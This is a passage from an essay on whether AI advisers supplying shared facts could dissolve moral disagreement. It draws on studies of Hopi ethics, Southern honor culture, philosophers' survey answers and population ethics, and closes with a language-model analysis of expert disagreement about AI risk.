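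An adviser could try to correct for this by making sure that both of them considered both people. It could also make matters worse without saying anything false. Goya-Tocchetto suggests that messages highlighting a group's vulnerability or invulnerability could change how people judge an issue. An adviser that did this would influence Ruth's verdict by directing her sympathy, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the choice of values to her. Still, people can act against a perception they know is misleading. Someone who trusts the evidence on modified food could vote to allow it while still finding it frightening.

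In other cases, calling something vulnerable expresses a value. Womick and colleagues asked 396 people about the American flag and the Bible. On average, people rated the vulnerability of these objects at 2.38, compared with 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. But they rated the flag and the Bible at only 1.40 out of 5 on whether they were in some sense alive or had a mind, compared with 1.06 for the pan and the concrete. Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible higher than liberals did on both questions. Womick and colleagues take this as a sign that people mean the vulnerability literally, but in their own analysis, belief that the objects are alive accounts for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable.

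Liberals and conservatives presumably agree about what burning physically does to a flag. A conservative who says that the flag is especially vulnerable to mistreatment probably mostly means that burning it *is* mistreatment, and no fact about flags would persuade a liberal of that.

The same difficulty arises with people, because "mistreatment" and "victimisation", like "cruel", both describe an act and express a moral judgment of it. Suppose Ruth and Daniel watch the same recording of a teenager insulting a state trooper. Daniel thinks the teenager mistreated the trooper, while Ruth thinks that putting up with insults is part of a trooper's job. Daniel would give troopers a higher vulnerability score than Ruth would, and the difference would look like a factual disagreement. Womick and colleagues criticise moral foundations theory for explaining moral judgments by other moral judgments,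 but two of their own three questions partly share this fault.

A difference in values could remain even if the questions used only neutral words. Schein and Gray note that even psychopaths can see that someone can suffer, so moral condemnation also requires caring. Two people could agree about exactly how much a deportation would hurt an immigrant family and how much illegal immigration hurts a low-paid citizen, but differ in how much they care about each harm. This would be the kind of difference in moral weight that moral foundations theory describes, though it would concern victims instead of principles.

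A more informative experiment would give liberals and conservatives the same figures, such as how often police officers and immigrants are assaulted, and then ask them about vulnerability and policy. If the two groups' answers to both questions moved closer together, the disagreement would have been at least partly factual. Womick and colleagues' experiment with the executive did not test this, because participants imagined harm without being told how likely it was.

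## Hopi ethics and honor in the American South

AI advisers could not dissolve every moral disagreement if two groups could share all the relevant factual beliefs and still judge the same act differently. Scholars have mostly looked for such a case by comparing cultures, because moral differences between cultures can be very large. But cultures also differ in religion, knowledge and livelihood, so a striking difference in customs may have little to do with values.

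The psychologist Karl Duncker made this point in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), and Solomon Asch developed it in *Social Psychology* (1952). They argued that people judge an act as they understand it, so two societies that seem to disagree about one act may really be judging two different acts. Asch discussed societies in which sons killed their parents before the parents became old and frail. They believed that the dead live on in the state of health they had when they died, so a mother who died blind and lame would remain so forever. A son who loved and respected his mother as much as any European son did might therefore kill her to spare her this.

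Sometimes the circumstances differ rather than the beliefs. Duncker observed that medieval Europeans usually borrowed money out of need, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from someone's misfortune. Later borrowers more often invested the money, and interest became the lender's share of the profit. Someone could consistently condemn the medieval lender and approve of the modern one, so an adviser would have no disagreement to settle.

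Duncker and Asch showed that beliefs and circumstances can explain some moral differences, but not that they explain all of them. Their view is also hard to refute, because a defender can always suppose that two groups differ in some belief nobody has asked about.

### Brandt and the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt held that a moral judgment is justified if it fits the attitudes a person would have when impartial, in a normal state of mind, and fully and vividly aware of the relevant facts. He therefore needed to know whether people who met these conditions would have the same attitudes. Anthropologists had described many unfamiliar customs but often said little about the factual beliefs behind them, so Brandt did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest.

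In *Hopi ethics* (1954), Brandt reported that Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them tied to a string. They played roughly with the birds, and few survived for long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one Hopi told him. "Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected many white Americans to object.

*As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich 2012, first published in 2005) describes how Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. He found that the Hopi did not think animals were insensitive to pain or would be rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. They also thought of animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did, which should have made them more protective. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that fieldwork is too uncertain to make anyone confident of this.

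The Hopi belief that animals feel pain does not quite rule out a factual source for the moral disagreement. Two people can agree that a bird on a string suffers but disagree about how much, just as Ruth and Daniel agreed that speed limiters save lives but disagreed about how many. Brandt's standard also required people to be vividly aware of the facts, and someone can know that a bird feels pain without ever dwelling on it.

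In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objected to Brandt's method, arguing that a researcher can't show that two groups differ in their basic values without first establishing that both understand the act they disagree about in the same way. She doubted that Brandt could have established this. What an act means to people depends on many of their other beliefs, and a visitor may not think to ask about the important ones. She also argued that cultures are not unified, so there may be no single Hopi view to report.

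Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, replies that disagreement between individuals raises the same problem, whether or not cultures are unified. Ruth and Daniel, for example, don't have to represent anyone but themselves for their disagreement to raise it. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a hidden difference in belief lies behind an apparent difference in values, but by the same reasoning an apparent agreement might hide a difference in values.

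### Insults and honor

White men in the North and South of the United States share a language, a government and much of their general outlook, so hidden differences in belief are less likely to explain their moral disagreements. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen tried to explain why white men commit more homicides in the South than in the North. The difference appears in killings that grow out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies or burglaries.

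Nisbett and Cohen traced the South's honor norms to its early white settlers, many of whom came from herding regions of Britain. Thieves could drive off a herder's animals, and the law offered him little protection. He needed a reputation for hitting back, and letting even a small insult pass could damage it. Most southerners no longer keep herds and can now call the police, but Nisbett and Cohen argued that the norms survive.

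National surveys fit this account. Southern white men were no more likely than other white men to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of a man who punches a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife. They were also more likely to call a man who doesn't fight back "not much of a man".

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), reported three experiments with white male students at the University of Michigan. Each student walked down a narrow corridor past a man at a filing cabinet, who was secretly working for the researchers. For some students, the man slammed the drawer shut, bumped the student with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". The others walked past without incident.

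In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged that 65% of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, while 85% of the insulted southerners were at least as angry as amused. The students then wrote an ending to a story in which Larry keeps making passes at Steve's fiancée. In the second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers took saliva samples before and after the insult to measure cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance.

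| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve injures or threatens Larry | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man six feet three inches tall and weighing 250 pounds walked straight towards each student in a corridor with room for only one of them. Insulted southerners stepped aside when he was about three feet away, compared with about nine feet for southerners who had not been insulted. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

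The insult did not make southerners more aggressive in every way. They did not volunteer for stronger electric shocks to prove how tough they were, and they did not expect more fights in stories where it was unclear whether anyone had been insulted. The students were mostly from well-off families, and the southerners among them had chosen to study in the North. Cohen and colleagues suspected the regional difference would be larger in the general population, but did not test this.

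These experiments are only indirect evidence of a moral disagreement, because they measured anger, hormones and behaviour. Someone can be furious about an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit the man who delivered it.

Another of Nisbett and Cohen's studies measured something closer to moral judgment. They sent hundreds of employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old with one criminal conviction. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight. The man had announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, then laughed at the applicant and challenged him to step outside. In the other, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money.

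The researchers analysed 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more cooperative and sympathetic than northern employers towards the applicant who had killed someone, but not towards the car thief. One southern employer assured the applicant who had killed someone that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in" and invited him to visit. No northern employer was as warm. Employers who answer such a letter may be unusual, but southerners are unlikely to have simply been more polite to applicants with a criminal record, because they were not significantly warmer than northerners towards the car thief.

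### Whether the difference would survive full information

The philosopher Richard Boyd expected almost all ordinary moral disagreement to disappear if people agreed on the non-moral facts. John Doris and Stephen Stich, later joined by Alexandra Plakias, used the research on honor to argue against him. Northern and southern employers would presumably agree about what happened in the bar, and everyone in the corridor knew that "asshole" was an insult. Doris and Stich could not imagine what further fact would lead the two sides to agree.

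Doris and Stich also considered other ways to explain the difference away. Southerners do not seem to be making excuses for themselves, since southern employers were sympathetic to a stranger from Michigan. There is also no evidence that southerners reason less well. Doris and Stich concluded that the two groups probably differ in their values about how a man should respond to an insult. They admitted that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence the code of honor causes. But southerners might also think honor is worth the violence, and Doris and Stich thought the burden of proof was on anyone who expects them to change their minds.

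Some factual beliefs might matter, though. An employer has to guess whether the applicant will be violent again. A southerner might think that a man who fought over his fiancée is no danger to his colleagues, while a northerner might think he has a dangerous temper. An AI adviser could check both guesses against the records of men with similar convictions.

People may also hold different factual beliefs about what happens to a man who ignores an insult. In the third insult experiment, the students guessed how another man saw them, and the most accurate guesser would win $100. If he had seen them take the insult, southerners tended to think he considered them less manly, whereas northerners hardly did. That belief can't fully explain the southerners' aggression, because they reacted in much the same way when nobody else had seen the insult. Still, Daniel might oppose backing down mainly because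 he thinks other people will then take advantage of him. His adviser might even have to tell him that this is true where he lives and false where Ruth lives. Daniel and Ruth would then be in different circumstances, like Duncker's two moneylenders.

Other critics question whether northerners and southerners really disagree about what is permissible. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, suggested that southerners may just be more willing to forgive violence. The friendly employer's letter fits this suggestion, because it called the killing "an unfortunate incident" and did not say that the applicant had been right to fight. The survey answers fit it less well, because many southerners criticised men who refused to fight.

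Doris and Plakias also reported an unpublished study in which Peng and colleagues checked some factual beliefs directly. Chinese and American students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. In the story, the authorities do not know who the murderer is, but many people will die in a riot unless someone is punished immediately, so the authorities frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say that it was right. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

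This is better evidence than the letters, because the researchers asked about the facts instead of assuming that the two groups agreed on them. But the students may have differed in beliefs that the questions did not cover. The Americans might have doubted that the truth would stay hidden, much as Royzman's students doubted that incest would do Julie and Mark no harm. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, points out that both groups seem to care about individual liberty and community harmony, since the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment. If so, the groups weigh these goods differently, which is still a difference in values.

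### Whether it would survive reflection

Fitzpatrick's main reply is that these judgments are quick intuitions. He borrows a model that Stich developed with Chandra Sripada, in which children absorb their group's norms without noticing and later apply them automatically. Most adults rarely examine these norms, so the studies show what people think before careful reflection. Many moral realists expect agreement only after such reflection.

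They usually have in mind a kind of reflection called reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and her beliefs about the world, and revises whichever fits worst until they all support one another. Daniel might notice that he excuses a man who kills over an insult but not one who kills over a debt. He would then look for a principle that justifies the distinction and, if he found none, change one of the judgments. Nobody asked the employers or the students to do anything like this.

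Stich argued that reflection would not lead different cultures to agree, because people who start with different intuitions would mostly just make small corrections to them. Fitzpatrick answers that making all of one's beliefs support one another is much harder than removing contradictions, and might force people to give up many of their original beliefs. Seeking out unfamiliar experiences and people with other views might change their beliefs further. But he does not claim that northerners and southerners would end up agreeing. He thinks nobody has solid grounds to predict either way, partly because philosophers have described this method of reflection so vaguely. He also concedes that people are not very good at it, partly because of motivated reasoning.

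If Fitzpatrick is right, the disagreement about honor may not be radical, but an adviser that only supplies facts would still do little to resolve it. In his account, people can know the facts and never apply them to the norms they grew up with. Daniel's adviser could give him accurate figures on bar fights for years without prompting him to ask why an insult should matter so much.

### Factual mistakes as an explanation of moral ones

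Smyth doubts that factual ignorance explains many of the moral beliefs we now consider badly wrong. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood attributes this to Aristotle's false belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was good for them. If Wedgwood is right, Aristotle made a mistake like that of the sons who killed their parents, and better information might have corrected it.

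Smyth's first objection is that a moral judgment can sound like a factual belief. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be "really human". But he was arguing with Jews, so he can't have thought they lacked human intelligence. He objected that they denied that Jesus was the Son of God, and he was right that they denied it. He was using "human" to express contempt, so learning more biology would not have changed his mind. The word "person" causes a similar difficulty in disputes about abortion.

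His other objection is that people often find factual reasons for a moral view they already hold. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say that they spread disease, but would probably still want to exterminate them after learning that they don't.

Smyth illustrates how much this could matter by supposing that 75% of moral beliefs come from gut feeling and 25% from factual beliefs, independently for each person in a dispute. Both people's views would then come from feeling in about 56% of disputes (0.75 × 0.75) and from factual beliefs in only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). Smyth considers 75% a cautious figure, but he takes it from Haidt's account of moral judgment, which other psychologists dispute. His conclusion that ignorance can definitely explain only 6% of disagreements also leaves out the remaining 38%, in which one person's view rests on factual beliefs and the other's on feeling.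 An adviser could end some of those disputes by changing one person's mind.

Smyth also predicts that readers who think honestly about capital punishment will find that deterrence has little to do with their view. He is probably right about most people, but enough people changed their answers when Gallup asked a hypothetical question in 1991 to suggest that an adviser might achieve more than he expects.

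### Intentions in ten societies

*Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared moral judgments in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. Participants judged stories about wrongs such as theft, battery and poisoning a well, which varied in whether the wrongdoer had meant to do it. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that people in all ten societies took intentions and circumstances into account, but that the two Western societies gave them more weight. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the emphasis on intentions in industrialised societies may be a fairly recent cultural norm rather than an inherent feature of human moral judgment.

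Everyone heard the same story, so the differences seem to be about how much an intention should matter, which is a question of value. But a factual belief could also have contributed. In some Pacific societies, people commonly hold that nobody can know what another person is thinking. Someone who believes this might not fully accept a storyteller's assurance that a poisoning was an accident.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in Fiji by McNamara and colleagues. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But when the researchers drew people's attention to what the characters were thinking, the Yasawans' judgments changed more than the other groups' did. The Yasawans may not usually consider other people's thoughts when judging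 an act. If so, part of the difference comes from attention rather than settled values.

According to the review, Barrett and colleagues' study is the largest systematic experiment of its kind. But the anthropologist Dan Sperber wrote in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, on Cognition and Culture, that he saw many serious weaknesses in the study's theory and methods.

### Why nobody has run the decisive test

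None of these researchers established that the people they compared agreed on every relevant fact. But explaining all the results by hidden factual disagreements would probably require a different one each for the Hopi children's birds, the southern employers' sympathy, the framing of an innocent man and the blame for accidents. Values more plausibly explain at least some of these differences, so the evidence is fairly good that some moral disagreement would remain after advisers had settled the facts.

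It is much weaker evidence about how much disagreement would remain once the facts were settled, because the cases were selected. Brandt was looking for a disagreement that facts could not explain, and Doris and his colleagues picked the studies that seemed to supply one. Someone defending Duncker and Asch could collect examples on the other side. Fitzpatrick mentions one, John Mikhail's research, which found striking similarities between cultures in judgments and norms about battery.

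The studies provide even less evidence about whether any of this disagreement is radical. Smyth argues that disagreements between real people are no evidence about what ideal reasoners would think. That goes too far, because if a disagreement survived every attempt to bring the people involved closer to ideal reasoning, that would be at least some reason to expect it to last. But researchers have hardly begun to make such attempts with the disagreements described here.

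In a decisive test, researchers would bring people who disagree to the same true beliefs about everything relevant, help them reflect carefully, and ask for their judgments again. The researchers would first have to find out which beliefs are relevant, and Moody-Adams's objection suggests they could never be sure they had found them all. They would also have to persuade people to accept the facts, some of which may concern an afterlife that nobody can observe.

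The reflection would be even harder to arrange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about which influences on a moral judgment count as distortions. Some would ask Daniel to set aside his anger at the insult, for example, while others think emotions can help people see what matters. If he and Ruth still disagreed after reflecting, anyone who had expected agreement could say the two had not reflected well enough.

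Testing what factual advisers could achieve would be easier, because it would not require agreement about how to reflect. Researchers could ask northern and southern employers which facts about the man in the bar would change their minds, investigate those facts, confirm that both groups believed the answers, and ask again whether they would hire him. A capable AI system could question each employer at length and follow up on whatever they mentioned, which was hardly practical for Nisbett and Cohen, who contacted employers by mail.

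## Moral philosophers who know the same facts

Nobody has run this test, but professional philosophers come closer than any other existing group to having taken it. They spend years thinking about hard questions and know the arguments against their own views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists give special weight to philosophers' disagreements for this reason. If well-informed, reflective people tend to reach the same moral views, philosophers should already be some way towards agreement. But philosophers are not experts on wages or murder rates, so we can be surest that they share the relevant facts when a question is about principles or supplies the facts itself.

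### Where philosophers agree and where they split

The latest PhilPapers Survey polled philosophers around the world on their views in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 who received it, 1,785 (23%) completed it, and more than half of those worked in the United States. Respondents came from every branch of philosophy, so many do not specialise in ethics. The figures for each answer count everyone who accepted it or leaned towards it.

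| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
| A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one | Switch, 63% | Don't switch, 13% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge will save the five people on the track below | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
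| Is it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, 45% |
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester, with no special circumstances? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and utilitarians are the best-known example. Deontologists think some acts are required or forbidden even when doing otherwise would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. None of the three had majority support, and about 15% of respondents endorsed some combination.

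Philosophers agree much more about some practical questions, such as capital punishment. Two philosophers picked at random have about a 27% chance of being on opposite sides of that question, compared with about 42% for two American adults in Pew's 2026 survey. Most philosophers also take the opposite side from most of the public.

The kind of person who becomes a philosopher may have opposed the death penalty from the start. In the survey, 53% of respondents favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, which is not typical of the American public. Many also live in countries that abolished the death penalty long ago. A survey of their present opinions therefore cannot show whether information and reflection turned them against it.

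The answers on eating animals are harder to explain by ignorance. Asked which beings are conscious, 89% accepted that cats are and 4% denied it. Presumably most would say the same about pigs and cows. So philosophers largely agree that farm animals have experiences but are almost evenly split over whether people may eat them. They could disagree about how much the animals suffer, which is a factual question, but they also disagree about how much that suffering matters.

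Surveys like this one also make philosophers look more divided than they are, because they leave out moral questions with obvious answers. Sampson points out in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that philosophers hardly disagree about whether pain is bad, or whether a person's hair colour is a reason to harm them.

### Cases that come with their facts

People's views on the death penalty can depend on their different beliefs about deterrence, wrongful convictions and prison sentences. The trolley case avoids this problem because its inventor decides how many people are on each track and what will happen to them, so an adviser would have nothing to add. If Ruth would switch the trolley and Daniel would not, their disagreement cannot be factual unless one of them doubts the description.

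People sometimes doubt such descriptions, as many did when given a story in which incest harmed nobody. The footbridge case is easier to doubt than most, because one man's body seems unlikely to stop a trolley, and nobody could be sure it would. If philosophers expected the push to fail, some of their reluctance would come from a factual doubt. But they are used to accepting strange assumptions, and the doubt would have to be very common to explain their answers. At least 41% would switch the trolley but did not say they would push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. Many philosophers explain the difference by saying that pushing the man uses him as a tool, while the person on the side track is merely in the way.

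So some disagreement remains even when everybody has the same complete information, although 83% of those who chose between switching and not switching would switch. Ruth and Daniel could likewise agree or still disagree once they have the same facts.

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood thinks trolley cases get too much attention. Commenting on Brian Leiter's essay *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (National Humanities Center, 2010), he argued that they are almost the only concrete cases on which supporters of rival theories disagree. In ordinary life, people have many options and can't be certain how any of them will turn out. Philosophers of every school agree that we should normally keep our promises, tell the truth and help people in need. Leiter replied that Mussolini and Roosevelt would both have agreed that trains should normally run on time, but that the word "normally" hides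 a disagreement that appears as soon as someone asks about the exceptions.

The survey supports Leiter here, because eating meat is a very ordinary moral question and philosophers are split on it. But Wedgwood is right that the trolley case is a poor guide to how often values cause disputes, because it stipulates the facts and so removes the factual disagreement that an adviser is supposed to help with.

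### Whether adding happy lives makes the world better

A policy can be set up in the same way. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) asked how to compare a world of people who live very well with one that contains many more people. In *The Lure of the Peak*, Kitcher considers this part of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the book's crowning achievement.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel live in a country of 10 million people whose government proposes a generous tax-funded grant for parents. Their advisers agree on every effect the grant would have, including how well each person's life would go on a scale where zero is a life barely worth living.

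| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| People who will exist either way | 10 million at 80 | 10 million at 78 |
| Extra people | None | 2 million at 75 |
| Total well-being | 800 million | 930 million |
| Average well-being | 80 | 77.5 |

Ruth and Daniel both accept the numbers in the table. Ruth believes that adding a happy life makes the world better. She counts a gain of 150 million for the extra people and a loss of 20 million for everyone else, so she supports the grant. Daniel believes that people who are never born miss nothing, and that a policy should be judged by its effects on those who will exist anyway. He counts only the loss of 20 million, so he opposes the grant.

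As with the speed limiters, other facts could have ended the dispute without changing anyone's values. If the extra workers had raised everyone else from 80 to 81, Daniel would have supported the grant too. But his disagreement with Ruth about happy lives would have come up again over some later policy on housing or climate change.

Each could try to change the other's mind. Daniel could point out that a billion people, each with a well-being of 1, have a total well-being of 1,000 million, so Ruth seems committed to preferring a vast population whose lives are barely worth living to 10 million people who flourish. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ruth could ask Daniel about a policy that creates 2 million people who will live in agony. If he thinks their misery counts against the policy, he has to explain why the happiness of other extra people counts for nothing. Both arguments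 are serious and either might persuade someone, but neither adds any information about the grant. Philosophers have known both arguments for decades and still disagree.

The table is also not purely factual, because an adviser can't rate a life at 75 without a view about what makes a life go well. In the PhilPapers Survey, 53% of respondents thought that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, 19% that well-being consists in getting what one wants, and 13% that it consists in pleasure or other experiences. An adviser who left the choice of values to Ruth and Daniel could report the extra people's incomes, illnesses and friendships, but Ruth and Daniel would each have to turn those facts into a score. They might therefore disagree about the grant before they reached the question of happy lives.

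### Leiter's argument from lasting disagreement

In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche*, Leiter (2009) argues that this kind of deadlock is evidence against objective moral truth. He means disagreement about foundations, such as whether an act is wrong because of its effect on people's well-being, rather than about whether it is wrong to break a particular promise. Philosophers have worked on such foundational questions for more than two thousand years, in seemingly excellent conditions for finding the truth, and have not agreed on a single answer. Mathematicians and physicists, by contrast, agree on a great deal across very different cultures. Leiter, following Nietzsche, thinks the best explanation is that there is no moral truth to find, and that philosophers have different psychological needs and are each persuaded by the arguments for a theory that satisfies their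 own.

Leiter argues largely by ruling out other explanations, beginning with ignorance. He quotes the philosopher Don Loeb, who found it very unlikely that the debate between utilitarians and followers of Immanuel Kant depends on non-moral facts. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would show whether an act is right because it respects people's dignity or because it produces the most happiness.

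Leiter also doubts that irrationality explains the disagreement. The Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell wrote a book against considering fairness in social policy. They argued that choosing fairness sometimes means passing up a chance to make people better off without making anyone worse off, which they thought irrational. Kantians disagree, but Leiter can't find a factual or logical mistake on either side that would explain why. He doesn't think self-interest explains it either, since many of the great moral philosophers were rich or did not care about money.

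Leiter accepts that ignorance may well explain disputes about particular economic and social policies, as Milton Friedman also thought. He also accepts that philosophers with rival theories often agree about concrete cases. If he is right, good advisers could still end many practical disputes, but they would not affect disagreements about foundations, because better information about the world would not change the needs that draw people to one theory or another.

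In replying to his critics at the National Humanities Center, Leiter noted that Peter Singer had conceded that the real impact of his book *Animal Liberation* came from its description of factory farms, not its philosophical arguments. Readers who stopped eating meat because of that description did not first have to decide whether utilitarianism is true. But Leiter thinks the description worked by arousing emotion, so a list of the same facts might have achieved less.

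Leiter's argument is weakest where it moves from disagreement to the absence of truth. Wedgwood objected that some questions are very hard. Historians have argued for at least half a century about whether the English Reformation was imposed from above or grew from below, and physicists argue about string theory, but few people conclude that these questions have no answers. Leiter replied that historians and physicists lack evidence. That distinction is fair, but it raises the question of what would count as evidence about the value of happy lives.

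Sampson has a more damaging objection. Philosophers also have lasting disagreements about what exists and what anyone can know, and Leiter is willing to accept that many of those questions have no true answer either. But his principle that the best explanation of lasting disagreement is a lack of facts is also disputed in this way. If the argument works, there is no fact about whether its main premise is correct. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, surveyed several arguments from disagreement and concluded that some clearly fail, while others raise challenges that realists may be able to meet.

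Ruth and Daniel mostly don't need to settle that debate. In another comment on Leiter's essay, Joshua Knobe observed that moral truths might exist even though philosophers' methods do nothing to help people agree on them. A truth that nobody could demonstrate to both Ruth and Daniel would not end their dispute about the grant. And people with similar enough psychological needs might come to agree even if there were no moral truth.

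### Whether time or reflection would help

Parfit thought it was too early to give up on moral agreement. He argued that belief in God had prevented people from reasoning freely about morality, and that few had tried to do ethics without religion until recently. *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the end of his *Reasons and Persons*, which says that since nobody can know how ethics will develop, "it is not irrational to have high hopes". He compared ethics to mathematics, where people do reach agreement. A mature ethics might take generations to develop, according to *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books.

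If Parfit is right, well-advised people would still disagree for now, but their descendants would disagree less, even without learning any more non-moral facts. An adviser that supplied only facts would do little to speed this up, though one that could reason about ethics better than any human might help. There is little sign of this change yet. Among philosophers who took the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions rose or fell by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so individuals could have moved in opposite directions, and 11 years is short for a process that might take generations. But Leiter notes that Kantians and utilitarians have been refining their theories for over two hundred years, and thinks each side increasingly talks only to itself.

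Parfit later tried to reconcile the two sides. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same moral rules. One is based on Kant, another on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the third on rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. He said their supporters were "climbing the same mountain" from different sides. If he was right, many philosophers disagree less than they believe, and an adviser might show Ruth and Daniel that they do too. However, Parfit had to revise Kant's theory to get this result, and he left out the kind of consequentialism that judges each act by its own results. His argument therefore doesn't cover someone who would push the man off the footbridge because four more people would survive.

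In *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, David Brink (1984) held that genuine moral disputes can in principle be resolved by coherentist reasoning, the idea behind reflective equilibrium. He later stressed that people have not reflected systematically enough. His view predicts that Ruth and Daniel would move closer if their advisers also helped them reflect in this way. It also suggests that people who have reflected a great deal should already disagree less than others. Philosophers' answers on capital punishment fit that prediction, unless selection explains them, but their answers on meat and on moral theory are discouraging.

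Reflection may fail to produce agreement because people start with different intuitions, as Stich argued about cultures. Sampson discusses the philosopher Justin Horn's example of environmentalists who disagree about whether trees and mountains are valuable in themselves or only because they benefit beings that can feel. Horn suspects that the two groups start from different intuitions and that even perfect reasoning would not bring them together. Careful reasoning could even widen a disagreement. If Ruth began by supporting one grant for parents and then applied her principle consistently, she might come to favour a much larger population than Daniel had imagined she wanted.

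Philosophers may also disagree because their job encourages it. Wedgwood points out that they are penalised for mistakes on easy questions, first as students and then when they look for work. On the hardest questions, nobody can prove them wrong, and the profession rewards original answers. They can also become attached to their own theories. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), which presents a paper by the philosopher Lewis Ross, describes philosophers as notoriously sceptical about deferring to one another. A philosopher who accepted a colleague's theory would have little to write about, whereas a chemist can build on a colleague's result without repeating the experiment.

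If this explanation is right, ordinary people with good advisers would agree more than philosophers do, because ordinary people are not paid to be original. Wedgwood adds that philosophers may not be very attached to the theories they defend. Someone who gives one theory a 40% chance of being true and two others 30% each could reasonably spend a career arguing for the first while thinking it probably false. Leiter sees no sign of such doubts in what moral philosophers write. The PhilPapers figures cannot settle whether Wedgwood or Leiter is right, because they combine people who accept a theory with people who only lean towards it.

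Selection could just as easily make philosophers agree too much. Most have had a similar education, and many have similar politics, so some of their agreement might disappear in a more varied group that knew just as much. Ordinary people also have other reasons to disagree, including party loyalty and money at stake. Ruth and Daniel might therefore end up closer together or further apart than two philosophers would.

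Their advisers could also tell Ruth and Daniel that philosophers who have spent far longer thinking about happy lives are still divided over them. Some philosophers hold that people should become much less confident when they learn that someone equally able and well informed disagrees with them. If Ruth and Daniel both followed this advice, they might stop arguing because neither was sure any more. But philosophers also disagree about the advice. In the PhilPapers Survey, 70% said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% said that they cannot.

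## Experts who disagree about the risks of AI

Surveys of philosophers record their conclusions but not where their arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those points of divergence in the debate over the risks of AI. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many prominent AI researchers, executives and critics.

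Language models did most of the analysis, starting by summarising what each guest had claimed about AI's risks and effects. They then extracted 1,943 conclusions from the summaries, along with the premises, both stated and unstated, that supported them. They labelled each premise as factual (something is or was the case), a forecast, causal, definitional (what a term covers) or evaluative (something is good or bad). At each step, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

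Koçak and colleagues then chose three debates, about whether AI could wipe out humanity, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. In each debate, the models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, the models searched for the conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a root if it did not depend on any other.

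For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people can manage its catastrophic risks by adding safeguards as systems gradually improve. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven conflicts between their views, three of which were roots. One was a forecast about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Another was a causal question about whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones. The third, which the models classed as factual, was whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

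The table shows the average share of each type among a pair's roots.

| Type of root conflict | Human extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitional | 4% | under 1% | 10% |

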